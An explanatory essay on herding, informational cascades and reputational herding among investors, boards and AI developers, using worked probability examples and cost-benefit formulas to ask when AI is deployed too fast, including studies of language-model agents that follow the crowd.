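# Herding among investors and boards and the speed of AI deployment

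## What herding is, and what counts as deploying AI too fast

Herding occurs when many decision makers choose the same action because they watch one another or because someone else compares them. Economists developed the main theories in the 1990s, mostly to explain why investors crowd into the same assets. The theories apply to any costly choice with an uncertain payoff that people can see each other make, which now includes spending on artificial intelligence (AI). A company that buys an AI system seldom knows in advance how well it will work in its own offices, but it often knows which of its rivals have already bought one.

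Several groups set the pace of AI deployment. Fund managers choose which companies get money. Company boards approve strategy and appoint and judge the chief executive, while executives pick the products and draw up the timetable. AI developers, the companies that train the models, decide when outsiders may use them. Inside an ordinary company, the chief executive seems to have the largest say, though how large depends on the question. The consultancy BCG (2026) reported in January that 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI. In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a March survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors, only 47% of chief executives said they were leading the work in practice.

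### Adoption and release

"Deployment" can refer to either of two decisions. Adoption is when a firm uses AI made by others in its own work or products, such as a hospital buying software that drafts discharge letters. Release is when an AI developer makes a new model available to users. Laws differ on which of these they mean. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, so the hospital is the deployer and the company that built the software is the "provider". California's SB 53, a law on the largest models, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) available to a third party, which is something the developer does rather than the hospital (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

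Adopters and developers both have an option between holding back and going ahead in full. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of company spending on AI, gives an adopter three choices: wait, run a pilot or go straight to full use. A developer can release a model to everyone or first give it to a limited group and study what happens. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build their theory in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* around the developer's choice. They recall that when they first presented it, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did so with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Both laws allow for this middle step. SB 53 does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deploying it, and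 the EU AI Act does not treat real-world testing that meets its conditions as placing a system on the market.

### Copying, learning and competing

Private information is what a decision maker knows from its own tests, staff and experience, before looking at what others do. An insurer's record of how often an AI claims assistant made mistakes in a trial is private information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that even when all the facts are public, each investor's opinion of how far to trust them is also private information. For example, every insurer can read the same published test score for a model, but each judges for itself whether the score means anything for flood claims.

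Bikhchandani and Sharma give a usable test of herding. An investor herds if she drops an investment she would otherwise have made because others stayed out, or makes one she would otherwise have declined because others are investing. Suppose the insurer's trial goes badly and it plans to wait. If it then signs a contract because four rivals announce that they are using similar assistants, it has herded by this test.

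Suppose instead that a developer halves the price of its model and fifty insurers sign up within a month. This looks like herding from outside, but each insurer responded to the price and would have signed up even if the others had not. This is called spurious herding, which is similar behaviour caused by shared news or circumstances rather than by copying. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard it as efficient, since people in the same position with the same facts ought to act alike. They also warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding in data, because so many factors affect any one investment.

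*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, separates two reasons a firm might respond to a competitor's AI investment. Through the learning channel, the competitor's action reveals something about how good the technology is. A law firm that sees a similar practice renew its contract for AI document review after a year may reasonably conclude that the software works. Through the competition channel, the competitor's action changes the firm's own profit from acting or waiting. If the other practice starts quoting lower fees, the law firm may need the software to keep its clients, even if it doubts the software's quality. In a large survey of German firms, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen companies information about AI adoption in their industry. Those already using AI cut their prices, which looks like a response to competitors rather than a lesson about the technology.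 Baumann and colleagues give the limiting case of a perfect monopolist, which can still learn from other firms' investment but has no competitors to fall behind.

Economists disagree about whether the competition channel counts as herding. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, list it as one of three causes, calling it payoff externalities. The other two are managers' concern for their reputations and informational cascades (situations in which it is rational to ignore one's own information because others' earlier actions outweigh it). Bikhchandani and Sharma set payoff externalities aside as unimportant in most financial markets. For AI, it is useful to treat competition separately because letting everyone see everyone else's test results should reduce mistakes that come from reading too much into other people's choices, but would not remove the fear of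 losing customers. Where moving first brings a lasting advantage, that fear can lead to a race.

### Three benchmarks for speed

Calling AI deployment "too fast" requires a comparison. Three are reasonable: what the firm would do on its own information, what it would do if all firms pooled their information, and what would be best for everyone the decision affects.

In an example from Bikhchandani and Sharma, a hundred investors are considering an emerging market. Twenty think it is worthwhile, eighty do not, and none knows the others' views. If each acted on her own assessment, twenty would invest. If they pooled their assessments, nobody would. But they decide one after another, and the first few happen to be optimists. Some of the pessimists see them invest and change their minds, more follow, and most of the hundred end up in a market that their combined knowledge would have led them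 to avoid. The same reasoning applies to decisions about an AI customer-service system.

Acting against one's own information is not always a mistake. An insurer whose AI trial went badly should change its mind if it learns that eighty other insurers had good trials. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares two situations. In the first, people see both what their predecessors did and the private evidence they acted on, so knowledge accumulates and everyone eventually settles on the right choice. In the second, people see only the actions. Everyone still ends up behaving alike, but often on the wrong choice, because public knowledge stops growing after a few people have acted. Firms deciding about AI are mostly in the second situation, because companies announce adoptions in press releases but rarely announce failed pilots.

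Comparing a firm's decision with its own information helps show whether it copied others, and comparing the decision with all the firms' pooled information helps show whether copying led to a worse choice. Devenow and Welch have the second comparison in mind when they limit herding to behaviour that can lead whole populations into choices worse than the best aggregate one. Herding can also make firms too cautious. If the early movers hold back, later firms may reject a useful system that their combined evidence supports.

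An industry can deploy AI faster than is good for everyone affected even if no firm copies another. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors that switch will be unable to switch back. The estimated danger falls as time passes without a disaster, so it is best to adopt slowly and speed up once the risk looks small. Everyone has the same beliefs about the danger, so firms have nothing to learn from rivals' choices, but they can still adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. Counterintuitively, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption, because the potential damage grows with its capabilities and a short delay sacrifices little of the long-run growth.

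*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) has a similar result for cyberattacks on firms that use AI. In its model, social welfare equals the firm's profit minus e·p·L, where p is the chance of a breach, L is the loss, and e is the weight of the loss that falls on outsiders. When e is above zero, the best level of deployment for society is never higher than the level the firm picks, and is often lower.

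Private interest can lead a developer to release a model too freely or to restrict it too much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) considers whether developers should publish their models' weights, the trained parameters with which anyone can run a model. It describes a laboratory that may release too freely because openness helps it set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product, while the harm from misuse falls on strangers. Another laboratory earns subscription fees and usage data by keeping its model closed, and may restrict it more than society would want. Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may expect less harm from their systems than the public does.

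### When testing first is worth the wait

A short calculation keeps these causes of haste apart. A company has an AI product ready. It can deploy at once, or it can test for T months and then deploy unless the test finds a fault. Call the chance that the product is unsafe q, the share of faults the test finds d, the harm from an unsafe product H, and the monthly benefit of a safe one b. Testing changes the result in only two cases. If the product is unsafe and the test catches it, the company avoids the harm, which is worth q·d·H on average. If the product was safe all along, the company has given up T months of benefit for nothing, at an average cost of (1−q)·b·T. An unsafe product that slips through the test does its harm either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Testing first is worthwhile when

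q·d·H > (1−q)·b·T

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being unsafe, a three-month test would find 60% of faults, and the harm from an unsafe product would equal 200 months of benefit. Testing would prevent an expected harm equal to 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 months of benefit, while the delay would lose an expected 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 months of benefit, so the company should test.

If the company bears only 30% of the harm, and customers or bystanders bear the rest, H falls to 60 for the company and the left side falls to 1.8, so it deploys at once. It does so without copying anyone or misjudging anything. With these numbers, a company tests only if it bears at least 47.5% of the harm. Testing is right for society whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 2.4%, but a company that bears 30% of the harm tests only when the chance exceeds about 7.7%.

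Herding changes q in the same formula. Suppose the company again bears the whole harm but can now watch its rivals. Its own trials suggest a 5% risk. Three competitors then deploy similar products, and the company infers that their trials went well and lowers its estimate to 2%. The two sides become 2.4 and 2.94, so it again deploys at once. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the competitors knew. If each had tested carefully, the pooled evidence may well support 2%, and the company has avoided an unnecessary three-month delay. If two of them deployed only because the first one did, the three deployments reflect only one company's evidence. The pooled estimate may then still be 5%, in which case the whole group has skipped a test that its combined evidence would have justified.

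The formula assumes that the test gives no false alarms and that waiting doesn't weaken the company's position against rivals. If the test wrongly failed one safe product in twenty, and the company then abandoned a product worth 60 further months of benefit, the expected cost of testing would double to 5.7 months and testing would barely be worthwhile. An expected loss of customers worth more than 3.15 months of benefit would make deploying the better choice in the first example. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* subtracts a cost of late entry from the value of waiting and of piloting, which makes immediate deployment easier to justify, but it leaves open how several adopters would react to one another.

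The share of faults found, d, also varies. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance that a trial yields information rises with the number of people in it, steeply at first and then more slowly, until it reaches certainty. A developer can therefore get a better test by exposing more people to the risk.

A more serious objection is that deployment is itself a kind of test. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". If a company can withdraw a faulty product before it does much damage, H is smaller and the company also learns from deploying early, so the formula overstates the value of waiting. The size of the overstatement depends on what the company learns. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, lessons from full use are of little value when they are tied to a brittle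 system that the firm will soon replace, while a firm can learn a good deal from a small pilot built around reusable evaluations and interchangeable models. The objection is weakest where the harm is irreversible or falls on people who never agreed to take part.

### What evidence would show herding

A wave of AI adoption is weak evidence of herding, since a price cut or a better model would produce the same wave. About 60% of the chief executives in *Split Decisions* believed that their boards were rushing AI, but a cautious executive with a well-informed board might give the same answer. BCG's January survey found that 94% of organisations would keep investing even if AI did not pay off in 2026, which is as consistent with a sober long-term plan as with herding.

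Evidence of herding has to show that a firm acted against its own information because others acted. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, writing for the New York Fed, criticize earlier empirical work for treating clusters of trades as herds. They instead built a model in which some traders have private news about a share's value, and used the order of buys and sells to estimate how often those traders went against it. For one company, Ashland Inc., in 1995, they estimated that herd buyers made up 2% of traders on average and herd sellers 4%, and that herding left the price on average 4% further from the share's true value. These proportions are modest, come from a single stock, and depend on the model being right about who knew what. Companies' decisions about AI leave no comparably detailed record.

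Experiments can test one half of the definition of herding, that a firm acts because others acted. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms to ask managers how many of their competitors used AI or robots, told a random half the true figure, and then asked about the firm's own plans. Because the half was chosen at random, a shared price cut or a new model cannot explain a difference in plans between the two groups. The design does not record whether a firm's own trials pointed the other way, so a firm that revises its plans upward may be learning something true rather than herding.

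A convincing case of herding would need a written record of the firm's private information from before its rivals moved. The record might include a pilot report that recommends delay, then a competitor's announcement, then a board approval that cites the competitor but no new finding about the product. Even that would not establish whether the directors took the rival's move as evidence that the product was good or feared losing customers to the rival. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an internal safety evaluation that calls for more testing, followed by a release soon after a rival's launch. Fear of losing customers is especially hard to rule out in that case, because a developer that waits may lose users it cannot win back.

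## Informational cascades: ignoring one's own evidence because others have acted

A firm that fears losing customers may hurry even when its own evidence favours waiting. Without that fear, firms that watch one another only to learn whether a technology works can still make the same mistake together, even if they all reason perfectly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in 1992, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

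### The model, firm by firm

Bikhchandani and colleagues begin their survey with the simplest version of the model, which applies to AI adoption with little change. Each firm in a line must adopt or reject the same AI system. The system is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, with even odds before anyone tests it. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer with probability p, which is the same for every firm and greater than one half. The firms decide one at a time, in an order that everyone knows. Each sees the earlier firms' choices but not their trial results. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

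Let p be 0.7. Firm 1 has only its own trial to go on, so it adopts after a good result and rejects after a bad one, and later firms can infer its result from its choice. If Firm 1 adopts, Firm 2 also adopts if its own trial went well. If Firm 2's trial went badly, the two results cancel and it tosses a coin.

Firm 3 now sees two adoptions, and its own trial has gone badly. If the system is good, Firm 1 had a 70% chance of a good trial and Firm 2 had an 85% chance of adopting (70% for a good trial, plus half of the remaining 30% for a bad trial followed by a coin toss), so the chance of both adopting was 59.5%. If the system is bad, the same steps give 30% times 65%, or 19.5%. Two adoptions are therefore about three times as likely with a good system as with a bad one. Firm 3's bad trial favours a bad system by only 7 to 3, which leaves the odds at about 1.3 to 1 that the system is good, so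 Firm 3 adopts against its own evidence. For any trial accuracy p, the odds are (1 + p) to (2 − p), which favours adopting whenever p is above one half.

Once Firms 1 and 2 have adopted the system, Firm 3 adopts it whether its own trial goes well or badly, so Firm 4 learns nothing from Firm 3's choice. Firm 4 therefore faces the same problem as Firm 3 and also adopts, as does every firm through Firm 100. The trials run by Firms 3 through 100 affect nobody's decision, including their own. If Firms 1 and 2 had both rejected the system, every later firm would have rejected it for the same reason. If one had adopted and the other had rejected, Firm 3 would have inferred that their trials cancelled out and relied on its own, as Firm 1 did.

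Cascades start quickly. With p at 0.7, the first two firms choose differently only 21% of the time, so a cascade has usually begun by the third firm, and about 96% of the time it has begun by the fifth. The outcome depends heavily on the chance order of the trials. If two good results came first and ninety-eight bad ones followed, all hundred firms would adopt.

The chance that two firms in a row settle on the right choice is p(1 + p)/2, and the chance that they settle on either choice is 1 − p + p². Dividing one by the other gives

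P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If a firm deciding alone on its own evidence is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a cascade settles on the right choice about 75% of the time. If a hundred firms showed one another their results and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

| Accuracy of one trial | Late firm that sees only earlier choices | Majority of 100 shared trials |
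|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that firms that see only one another's choices get less than half of the improvement that sharing trial results would bring, no matter how accurate the trials are.

In the model, trials are also free, but an AI pilot costs something. Suppose Firm 2 has watched Firm 1 act on a trial that is right 70% of the time. If Firm 2 pays for its own equally accurate trial, a matching result confirms what it already planned to do, and a conflicting result leaves the odds even, so it does no better than by copying Firm 1. Firm 2 therefore copies without running a trial, as does every later firm, and the whole industry acts on one firm's test. This conclusion depends on the firms being alike. A firm that could run a much better trial than Firm 1's, or whose business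 is quite different, would still have a reason to test.

### Wrong refusals and wrong adoptions

The basic model predicts that firms will make mistakes, but not that they will rush to adopt. With trials that are 70% accurate, an industry adopts a bad system about a quarter of the time and rejects a good one equally often. As an example of mistaken rejection, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite patients awaiting a transplant who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had done so. The model can explain a rush into AI only with an added assumption that favours adoption.

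*On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) assumes that a successful investment pays so well that investors would go ahead on the initial odds alone. One visible investment is then enough to start a cascade, because the next investor, even with a bad signal, is back at the initial odds and still invests. A cascade of staying out takes two refusals in a row. If private signals are right 70% of the time, everyone ends up investing in about 38% of bad projects and passing over about 11% of good ones. The imbalance is not irrational in itself, since missing a good project costs these investors more than backing a bad one. But because of the cascade, they lose the chance to avoid most errors of both kinds by seeing one another's signals.

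Firms also skew the evidence others see, because they tend to announce adoptions but not rejections. Suppose a technology is bad and 100 firms each decide whether to adopt it based only on their own trial, which is 60% accurate. About 60 trials go badly and 40 go well. The 40 firms with good results put out press releases, while the other 60 drop the idea without announcing it.

If a newcomer sees forty adopters, counts each one as a good trial and ignores the firms that did not adopt, it will put the odds that the technology works at about 11 million to 1 (1.5 to the 40th power). If it could see all hundred results, it would find sixty bad trials and forty good ones, and the odds would be about 3,300 to 1 against.

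To correct for this, the newcomer needs to know how many firms considered the technology as well as how many adopted it. A good technology would have won over about 60 of the 100 firms, so 40 is a poor showing. Forty adoptions are good news only if fewer than 80 firms considered it. If nobody keeps that count, the newcomer can use the timing of adoptions instead. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck cite a model by Herrera and Hörner in which firms see when earlier firms invested. A firm that arrives late and finds few adopters can infer that others considered investing and declined. The newcomer should also ask how many of the 40 relied on their own trials, since those that copied add no evidence.

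In theory, hidden refusals push a group towards adoption. Guarino and co-authors analysed a case in which people see only the number of earlier investments and don't know their own place in line. A cascade of refusals cannot occur, because if everyone who saw no investments refused, nobody would ever invest. Seeing none would then carry no information, and a person with a good signal would do better to invest. Cascades of investment can still occur. In a group of ten with signals that are 70% accurate, they begin once four people have invested.

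Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested this in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* with 195 participants, mostly students, at University College London. Each participant said whether they would invest for every possible number of earlier investments, given either a good or a bad signal. The theory predicts investment in about 59% of decisions in groups of ten and nineteen, although half of the projects are bad. Participants invested in 40% of cases in the groups of ten and 37% in the groups of nineteen. Those who had a good signal and saw no earlier investments should always have invested, but in the groups of ten only 46% did. They seem to have treated the absence of earlier investments as worse news than it was.

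The experiment is therefore evidence that hidden refusals don't always produce a rush, and can also hold back a good technology that has no visible users yet. The students behaved differently once many others had invested. In the groups of ten, 88% of those with a bad signal invested after seeing nine others do so. This second result is closer to the situation of AI in 2026, which has plenty of visible adopters. However, the students knew how many people were in their group, while a firm reading press releases seldom knows how many other firms have considered adopting AI.

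### Fragile herds and influential leaders

A cascade in the basic model rests on very little evidence, and every firm in it knows this. After two adoptions the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of the system, and they stay there through a thousand more because those firms are copying. If an industry body then publishes one more trial, no more accurate than any firm's own, and the result is bad, the odds drop to 1.3 to 1. The next firm will follow its own trial, adopting the system if the result was good and rejecting it if it was bad. The cascade therefore ends, however many firms have copied, and choices start to carry information again.

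Even the possibility that the right choice has changed can break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a cascade of a hundred firms, followed by a 10% chance that the technology's value is redrawn at random, which means a 5% chance that the right choice has switched. Firm 101 goes back to relying on its own trial. By the time a new cascade forms, the chance that the industry has reversed its choice is a little over 9%, nearly double the chance that the right choice has switched. A new AI model is roughly this kind of redraw, so the theory suggests that firms will change course more often than the technology warrants.

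Herds among real firms may be harder to break than this, because the fragility depends on each firm recognising that most of the others copied. Eyster and Rabin modelled people who treat every earlier choice as an independent judgement. These people become more confident as more of the others make the same choice, even when it is wrong. They see a thousand adoptions as a thousand good trials, so one bad result hardly changes their minds. Penalties for standing apart would also make a herd harder to break.

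A late refusal can be unusually informative. In a model by Callander and Hörner, some people are far better informed than others, and nobody can tell who they are. A person who goes against the crowd is more likely to be well informed, because a poorly informed person in the same position would have followed it. If nine insurers buy a claims assistant and the tenth declines after a long trial, a careful eleventh may have reason to decline too.

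By the same logic, a well-informed leader that moves early can make the industry as a whole less accurate. Suppose Firm 1's trials are 71% accurate and everyone else's are 70% accurate. When Firm 2's result conflicts with Firm 1's choice, it no longer tosses a coin, because Firm 1's evidence is slightly better. It copies Firm 1, and so does every later firm. The industry is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% without a leader. It gains from following a leader only if the leader is more than 75% accurate.

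This is why the order of moves matters. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges spoke before they knew what the senior ones thought. Bikhchandani and colleagues also find that a public test result can lead people to ignore their own evidence, just as a leader's choice can, if it comes out before anyone has acted and is only slightly better than private trials. This complicates policies that publish information.

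Overconfidence can make a correct cascade more likely. If Firm 2 wrongly thinks its own trial is a little better than Firm 1's, it always follows its own result, so two matching choices reflect two matching trials. The long-run chance of a correct cascade then rises from 75% to about 81%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that a wrong cascade can last forever only if there is a limit to how strong any one firm's evidence can be. If some firm may eventually run a trial conclusive enough to outweigh any number of predecessors' decisions, the industry ends up with the right answer. But this can take so long that an observer could not tell it apart from a permanent mistake.

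### Partial commitments and the option to wait

The firms in the basic model can only say yes or no, and critics have argued that its cascades depend mostly on this assumption. If a firm can choose how much to spend, a bad trial will make it spend a little less than it otherwise would, and later firms can infer the result from the amount. When spending varies smoothly, each firm's decision keeps revealing information, and everyone eventually learns the truth.

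A few intermediate options are not enough, though, and can make matters worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a choice between staying out, going halfway and going all in, where the loss is the square of the distance between a firm's choice and the right one. If trials are 70% accurate, a firm that follows its result loses 0.3 on average, while one that goes halfway always loses 0.25. So Firm 1 goes halfway whatever its trial shows, other firms learn nothing from its choice, and the industry settles in the middle. The typical long-run error is 0.5, compared with about 0.39 when firms can only say yes or no. With five options it falls below 0.2. If trials are only 51% accurate, even 49 options leave everyone bunched around the middle.

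The middle option resembles an AI pilot, except that a real pilot gives the firm running it some new information. Outsiders learn less, because if nearly every firm announces a pilot, rivals cannot tell from an announcement whether the results are excellent or terrible.

Real firms can also choose when to act, and a firm that waits can learn from what others do. If every firm with encouraging evidence invested at once, any one of them could gain by waiting briefly to see how many others had invested. If they all waited, they would learn nothing from each other, and each would do better to invest. In a 1994 model by Chamley and Gale, each of these firms therefore invests with some probability. When few happen to invest, the others take it as bad news, and investment can stop altogether even though many firms have favourable evidence. Firms in that model tend to delay too much.

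Delay can also end in a sudden rush to adopt. In a model by Zhang, each firm knows how accurate its own trial is but not how accurate the others' are. The better a firm's evidence, the less it gains by waiting, so the best-informed firm goes first and every other firm follows immediately. The result is a long quiet period and then a burst of adoption that reflects a single firm's trial, though an outsider might conclude that something important about the technology had come to light.

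Chari and Kehoe model investors who choose both when to invest and how much. Each period, one investor receives a new private signal. An investor who waits might learn enough to stay out or to choose a better amount, but she gives up the returns she would have earned in the meantime. An investor who gets a good signal early on invests at once, and the others see it. The remaining benefits of waiting are then smaller than the cost, so they all invest in the next period, before further signals can reveal a mistake. When investors must move in a fixed order, letting them choose how much to invest rules out herds of investment, but these herds can occur again if investors also choose when to invest.

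The result holds only if investors lose neither too much nor too little by waiting. If they were very patient, or if getting the amount exactly right mattered a great deal, they would wait for more evidence. If they were very impatient, they would invest immediately and have nobody to copy. Chari and Kehoe also consider investors who can share their signals. When investors move in a fixed order, they share honestly and herds disappear. But if they can choose when to invest, and those who invest early earn even slightly more, herds can persist even when investors can share information.

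### Do people behave this way?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with a game. The experimenters chose one of two urns, and each participant privately saw a ball drawn from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was, earning money for a correct guess. When the early guesses agreed, most rounds produced a cascade in which later players followed them. Cavatorta and colleagues report that in similar experiments since, people who should ignore their own signal typically do so 65% to 75% of the time.

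The missing 25% to 35% led researchers to ask whether people copy too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and compared players' choices with those that would have earned them the most, given how the other players actually behaved. A player should go against her own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players earned 53% of what they could have earned, barely more than by guessing at random.

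The size of this effect is disputed. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, challenged how Weizsäcker estimated the payoffs. In later work with more data, they found that people do overrate their own signals, but by less than he had reported. Cavatorta and colleagues also point out that in the standard game, copying is already sensible once one guess leads by a single vote, so the game can reveal too little copying but can hardly reveal too much. When they used a design that could reveal both mistakes, students underrated good signals and, in the largest groups, overrated bad ones.

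Financial professionals also copy one another. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2007) describes a field experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade that found traders following the incorrect choices of others instead of their own signals. Cipriani and Guarino ran a trading game with 32 financial professionals, who acted on their private information in only 46% to 51% of decisions. About 20% of their decisions belonged to cascades. Prices in that game moved with the trades, so traders who followed the crowd got worse prices, a penalty that a firm copying a rival's AI purchase usually doesn't face.

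Whether copying does harm depends heavily on how the game is set up. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) studied 606 students who played in groups over twenty rounds. An urn held six balls of one colour and four of another, and the students had to guess the majority colour. Each saw a new ball every round. In one version, everyone in a group of eight also saw everyone else's balls. In another, they saw both the balls and all the past guesses. Students did better when they saw the guesses, even though the guesses added no new information. They relied on one another mostly when the balls they had seen were nearly evenly split and so hard to interpret, which suggests that they were using others' guesses to help work out what the balls implied.

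Students who saw their own balls and other people's guesses also did better than those who saw only their own balls. But in that version, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Larger groups did better only when everyone could see all the evidence. This suggests that when firms can see one another's AI purchases but not the results, the hundredth visible adopter adds little information.

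These students had twenty chances to correct themselves and received fresh evidence before each one. A company has similar chances if it renews a software subscription every year, but not if it rebuilds its operations around a single supplier. The closest laboratory match to a wave of announcements may be a game by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people move at the same time in each round. Because all four have seen the same earlier rounds, their guesses overlap, and a careful player has to discount the overlap, which sometimes means going against the majority. Few players did this. Agranov and colleagues describe this as one of the first settings in which players would have done better on average to ignore everyone else. A bank faces the same problem when forty others announce AI projects in the same quarter after reading the same earlier announcements.

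### AI agents in the herd

Some firms now ask AI systems to screen products or recommend investments. Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions about whether such systems follow the crowd less than people do.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, put four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon through Cipriani and Guarino's trading game. Depending on the version of the game, the models acted on their private information 61% to 97% of the time, well above the professionals' range. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of their decisions, and when the models ignored their own signal, they tended to trade against the market trend. They sometimes lost money by ignoring the information in others' trades. When Hansen and Lee added instructions on how to maximise profit, the models followed others more often when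 doing so was profitable, but remained reluctant to herd.

The choice of colours affected the models' decisions, so the models were not simply calculating. The game used neutral colours to tell traders whether an asset was likely to be worth a lot or a little. When Hansen and Lee made red mean good news and green mean bad news, very few of the models' decisions were rational.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave agents a task closer to choosing among many suppliers. Each agent looked at the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents had no information about others, some saw how many recommendations each song already had, and some saw the songs ranked by that number. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents. The researchers divided each model's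 agents into separate populations to see whether the same songs won each time.

When AI agents recommending songs could see how often each song had been chosen, their choices differed from those the same model's agents made independently. The difference was about nine times as large as among people in an earlier experiment with music downloads, or about four times as large when the songs were ranked. In the ranked version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. More capable models herded less, with GPT-5 close to the human level, and newer models may herd even less. The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics. A song recommendation also can't be right or wrong in the way a trade can.

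The two studies probably conflict largely because their tasks differed. Hansen and Lee gave their models a private clue of stated accuracy and one asset to judge. Hashemi and colleagues' agents could examine only four of 48 songs, so popularity affected which songs they examined before it affected what they thought of them. A company that asks an AI to draw up a shortlist of vendors is giving it a task like the second one, and a popular product may keep the AI from examining a better one.

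### When everyone asks the same adviser

An AI system that never follows a crowd can still create one if many firms consult it. Suppose that five firms adopt a payroll tool. If each relied on its own independent trial, with 70% accuracy, the odds that the tool is good are about 69 to 1. If all five asked the same chatbot, and it is right 70% of the time, they have only one piece of evidence between them and the odds are 7 to 3. A sixth firm whose own trial went badly should still follow the five in the first case, but in the second its trial offsets the chatbot's advice and the odds are even.

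The sixth firm seldom knows how the others decided, but their agreement is some evidence that they relied on the same source. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that three firms ran independent trials of a product or that they all took advice from the same AI. Three independent trials agree only 37% of the time, while three firms that follow one adviser always agree. If all three adopt the product, the observer should raise the chance that they shared an adviser from 50% to 73%. The odds that the product is good are then about 3.2 to 1, compared with nearly 13 to 1 if the trials were known to be independent.

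Shared advice therefore makes firms act alike more often, but it also gives a careful observer a reason to discount a run of similar decisions and return to its own evidence sooner. An observer that doesn't consider where the advice came from won't discount the run, and will be most swayed by other firms' decisions when those firms have the least information between them.

Advice that would improve each firm's decision if it acted alone can make the industry as a whole less accurate. Suppose that every firm can consult an AI that is right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the firm's own 70% trial. Each firm sensibly follows the AI, so the whole industry is right 71% of the time. Without the AI, firms that watched one another's choices would have reached 75%. A slightly better-informed leader would have the same effect as the AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time is worth following,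 but in the other 10% of cases every firm is wrong at once, and none can detect the mistake from the others' choices.

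## Reputational herding: copying others to protect a career

Reputational herding means copying others to protect one's reputation as a competent decision maker, even when one's own information favors a different choice. In the cascade model, firms want to choose correctly and copy because other firms' choices carry evidence. But a person decides for the firm, and that person may care more about looking competent than about the firm's profit. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that such copying can be rational for a manager who worries about their reputation in the job market, although society loses by it.

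### Anna, Ben and the claims system

Their model has two managers who decide one after the other. Suppose they are Anna and Ben, who each run an insurer that could buy the same AI claims system. Each has private information about the system, such as the result of a trial. Anna decides first, and Ben sees what she does. An able manager's trials tend to be right, while a less able manager's trials are noise. Nobody, including Anna and Ben, knows who is able. Eventually everyone learns whether the system works, and the people who hire managers revise their opinion of both. Anna and Ben care only about that opinion.

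Scharfstein and Stein's result depends mainly on one more assumption. Able managers see the same things, so they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas less able managers err at random. A disagreement between Anna and Ben therefore suggests that at least one of them is less able.

This example uses invented numbers. Each manager has a 50% chance of being able, and the system has a 50% chance of working. An able manager's trial is right 80% of the time, a less able manager's trial is right 50% of the time, and two able managers always get the same result. For the moment, observers assume that each manager simply followed the trial result. They start by giving Ben a 50% chance of being able and then revise that estimate as follows.

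| What the two managers did | If the system works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna buys, Ben buys | 65% | 46% |
| Anna buys, Ben stays out | 13% | 53% |
| Anna stays out, Ben buys | 53% | 13% |
| Anna stays out, Ben stays out | 46% | 65% |

If Ben buys a system that fails, the chance that he is an able manager is 46% if Anna bought it too and 13% if she did not. The gap comes from shared blame. When both buy, Ben can argue that the evidence fooled all the able managers. Two able managers would both have had a misleading trial 20% of the time, one able and one less able manager 10% of the time, and two less able managers 25% of the time. The four combinations of ability were equally likely before the purchase, so if both bought, the chance that Ben is able is (20 + 10) out of (20 + 10 + 10 + 25), or 46%. If Anna correctly stayed out, the two cannot both be able, so Ben loses that excuse.

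Suppose Anna has bought the system and Ben's own trial has gone badly. The two results cancel, so he thinks the system has an even chance of working. If he stays out, his reputation will end at 13% or 53%, which averages 33%. If he buys, it will end at 65% or 46%, which averages 56%, so he buys.

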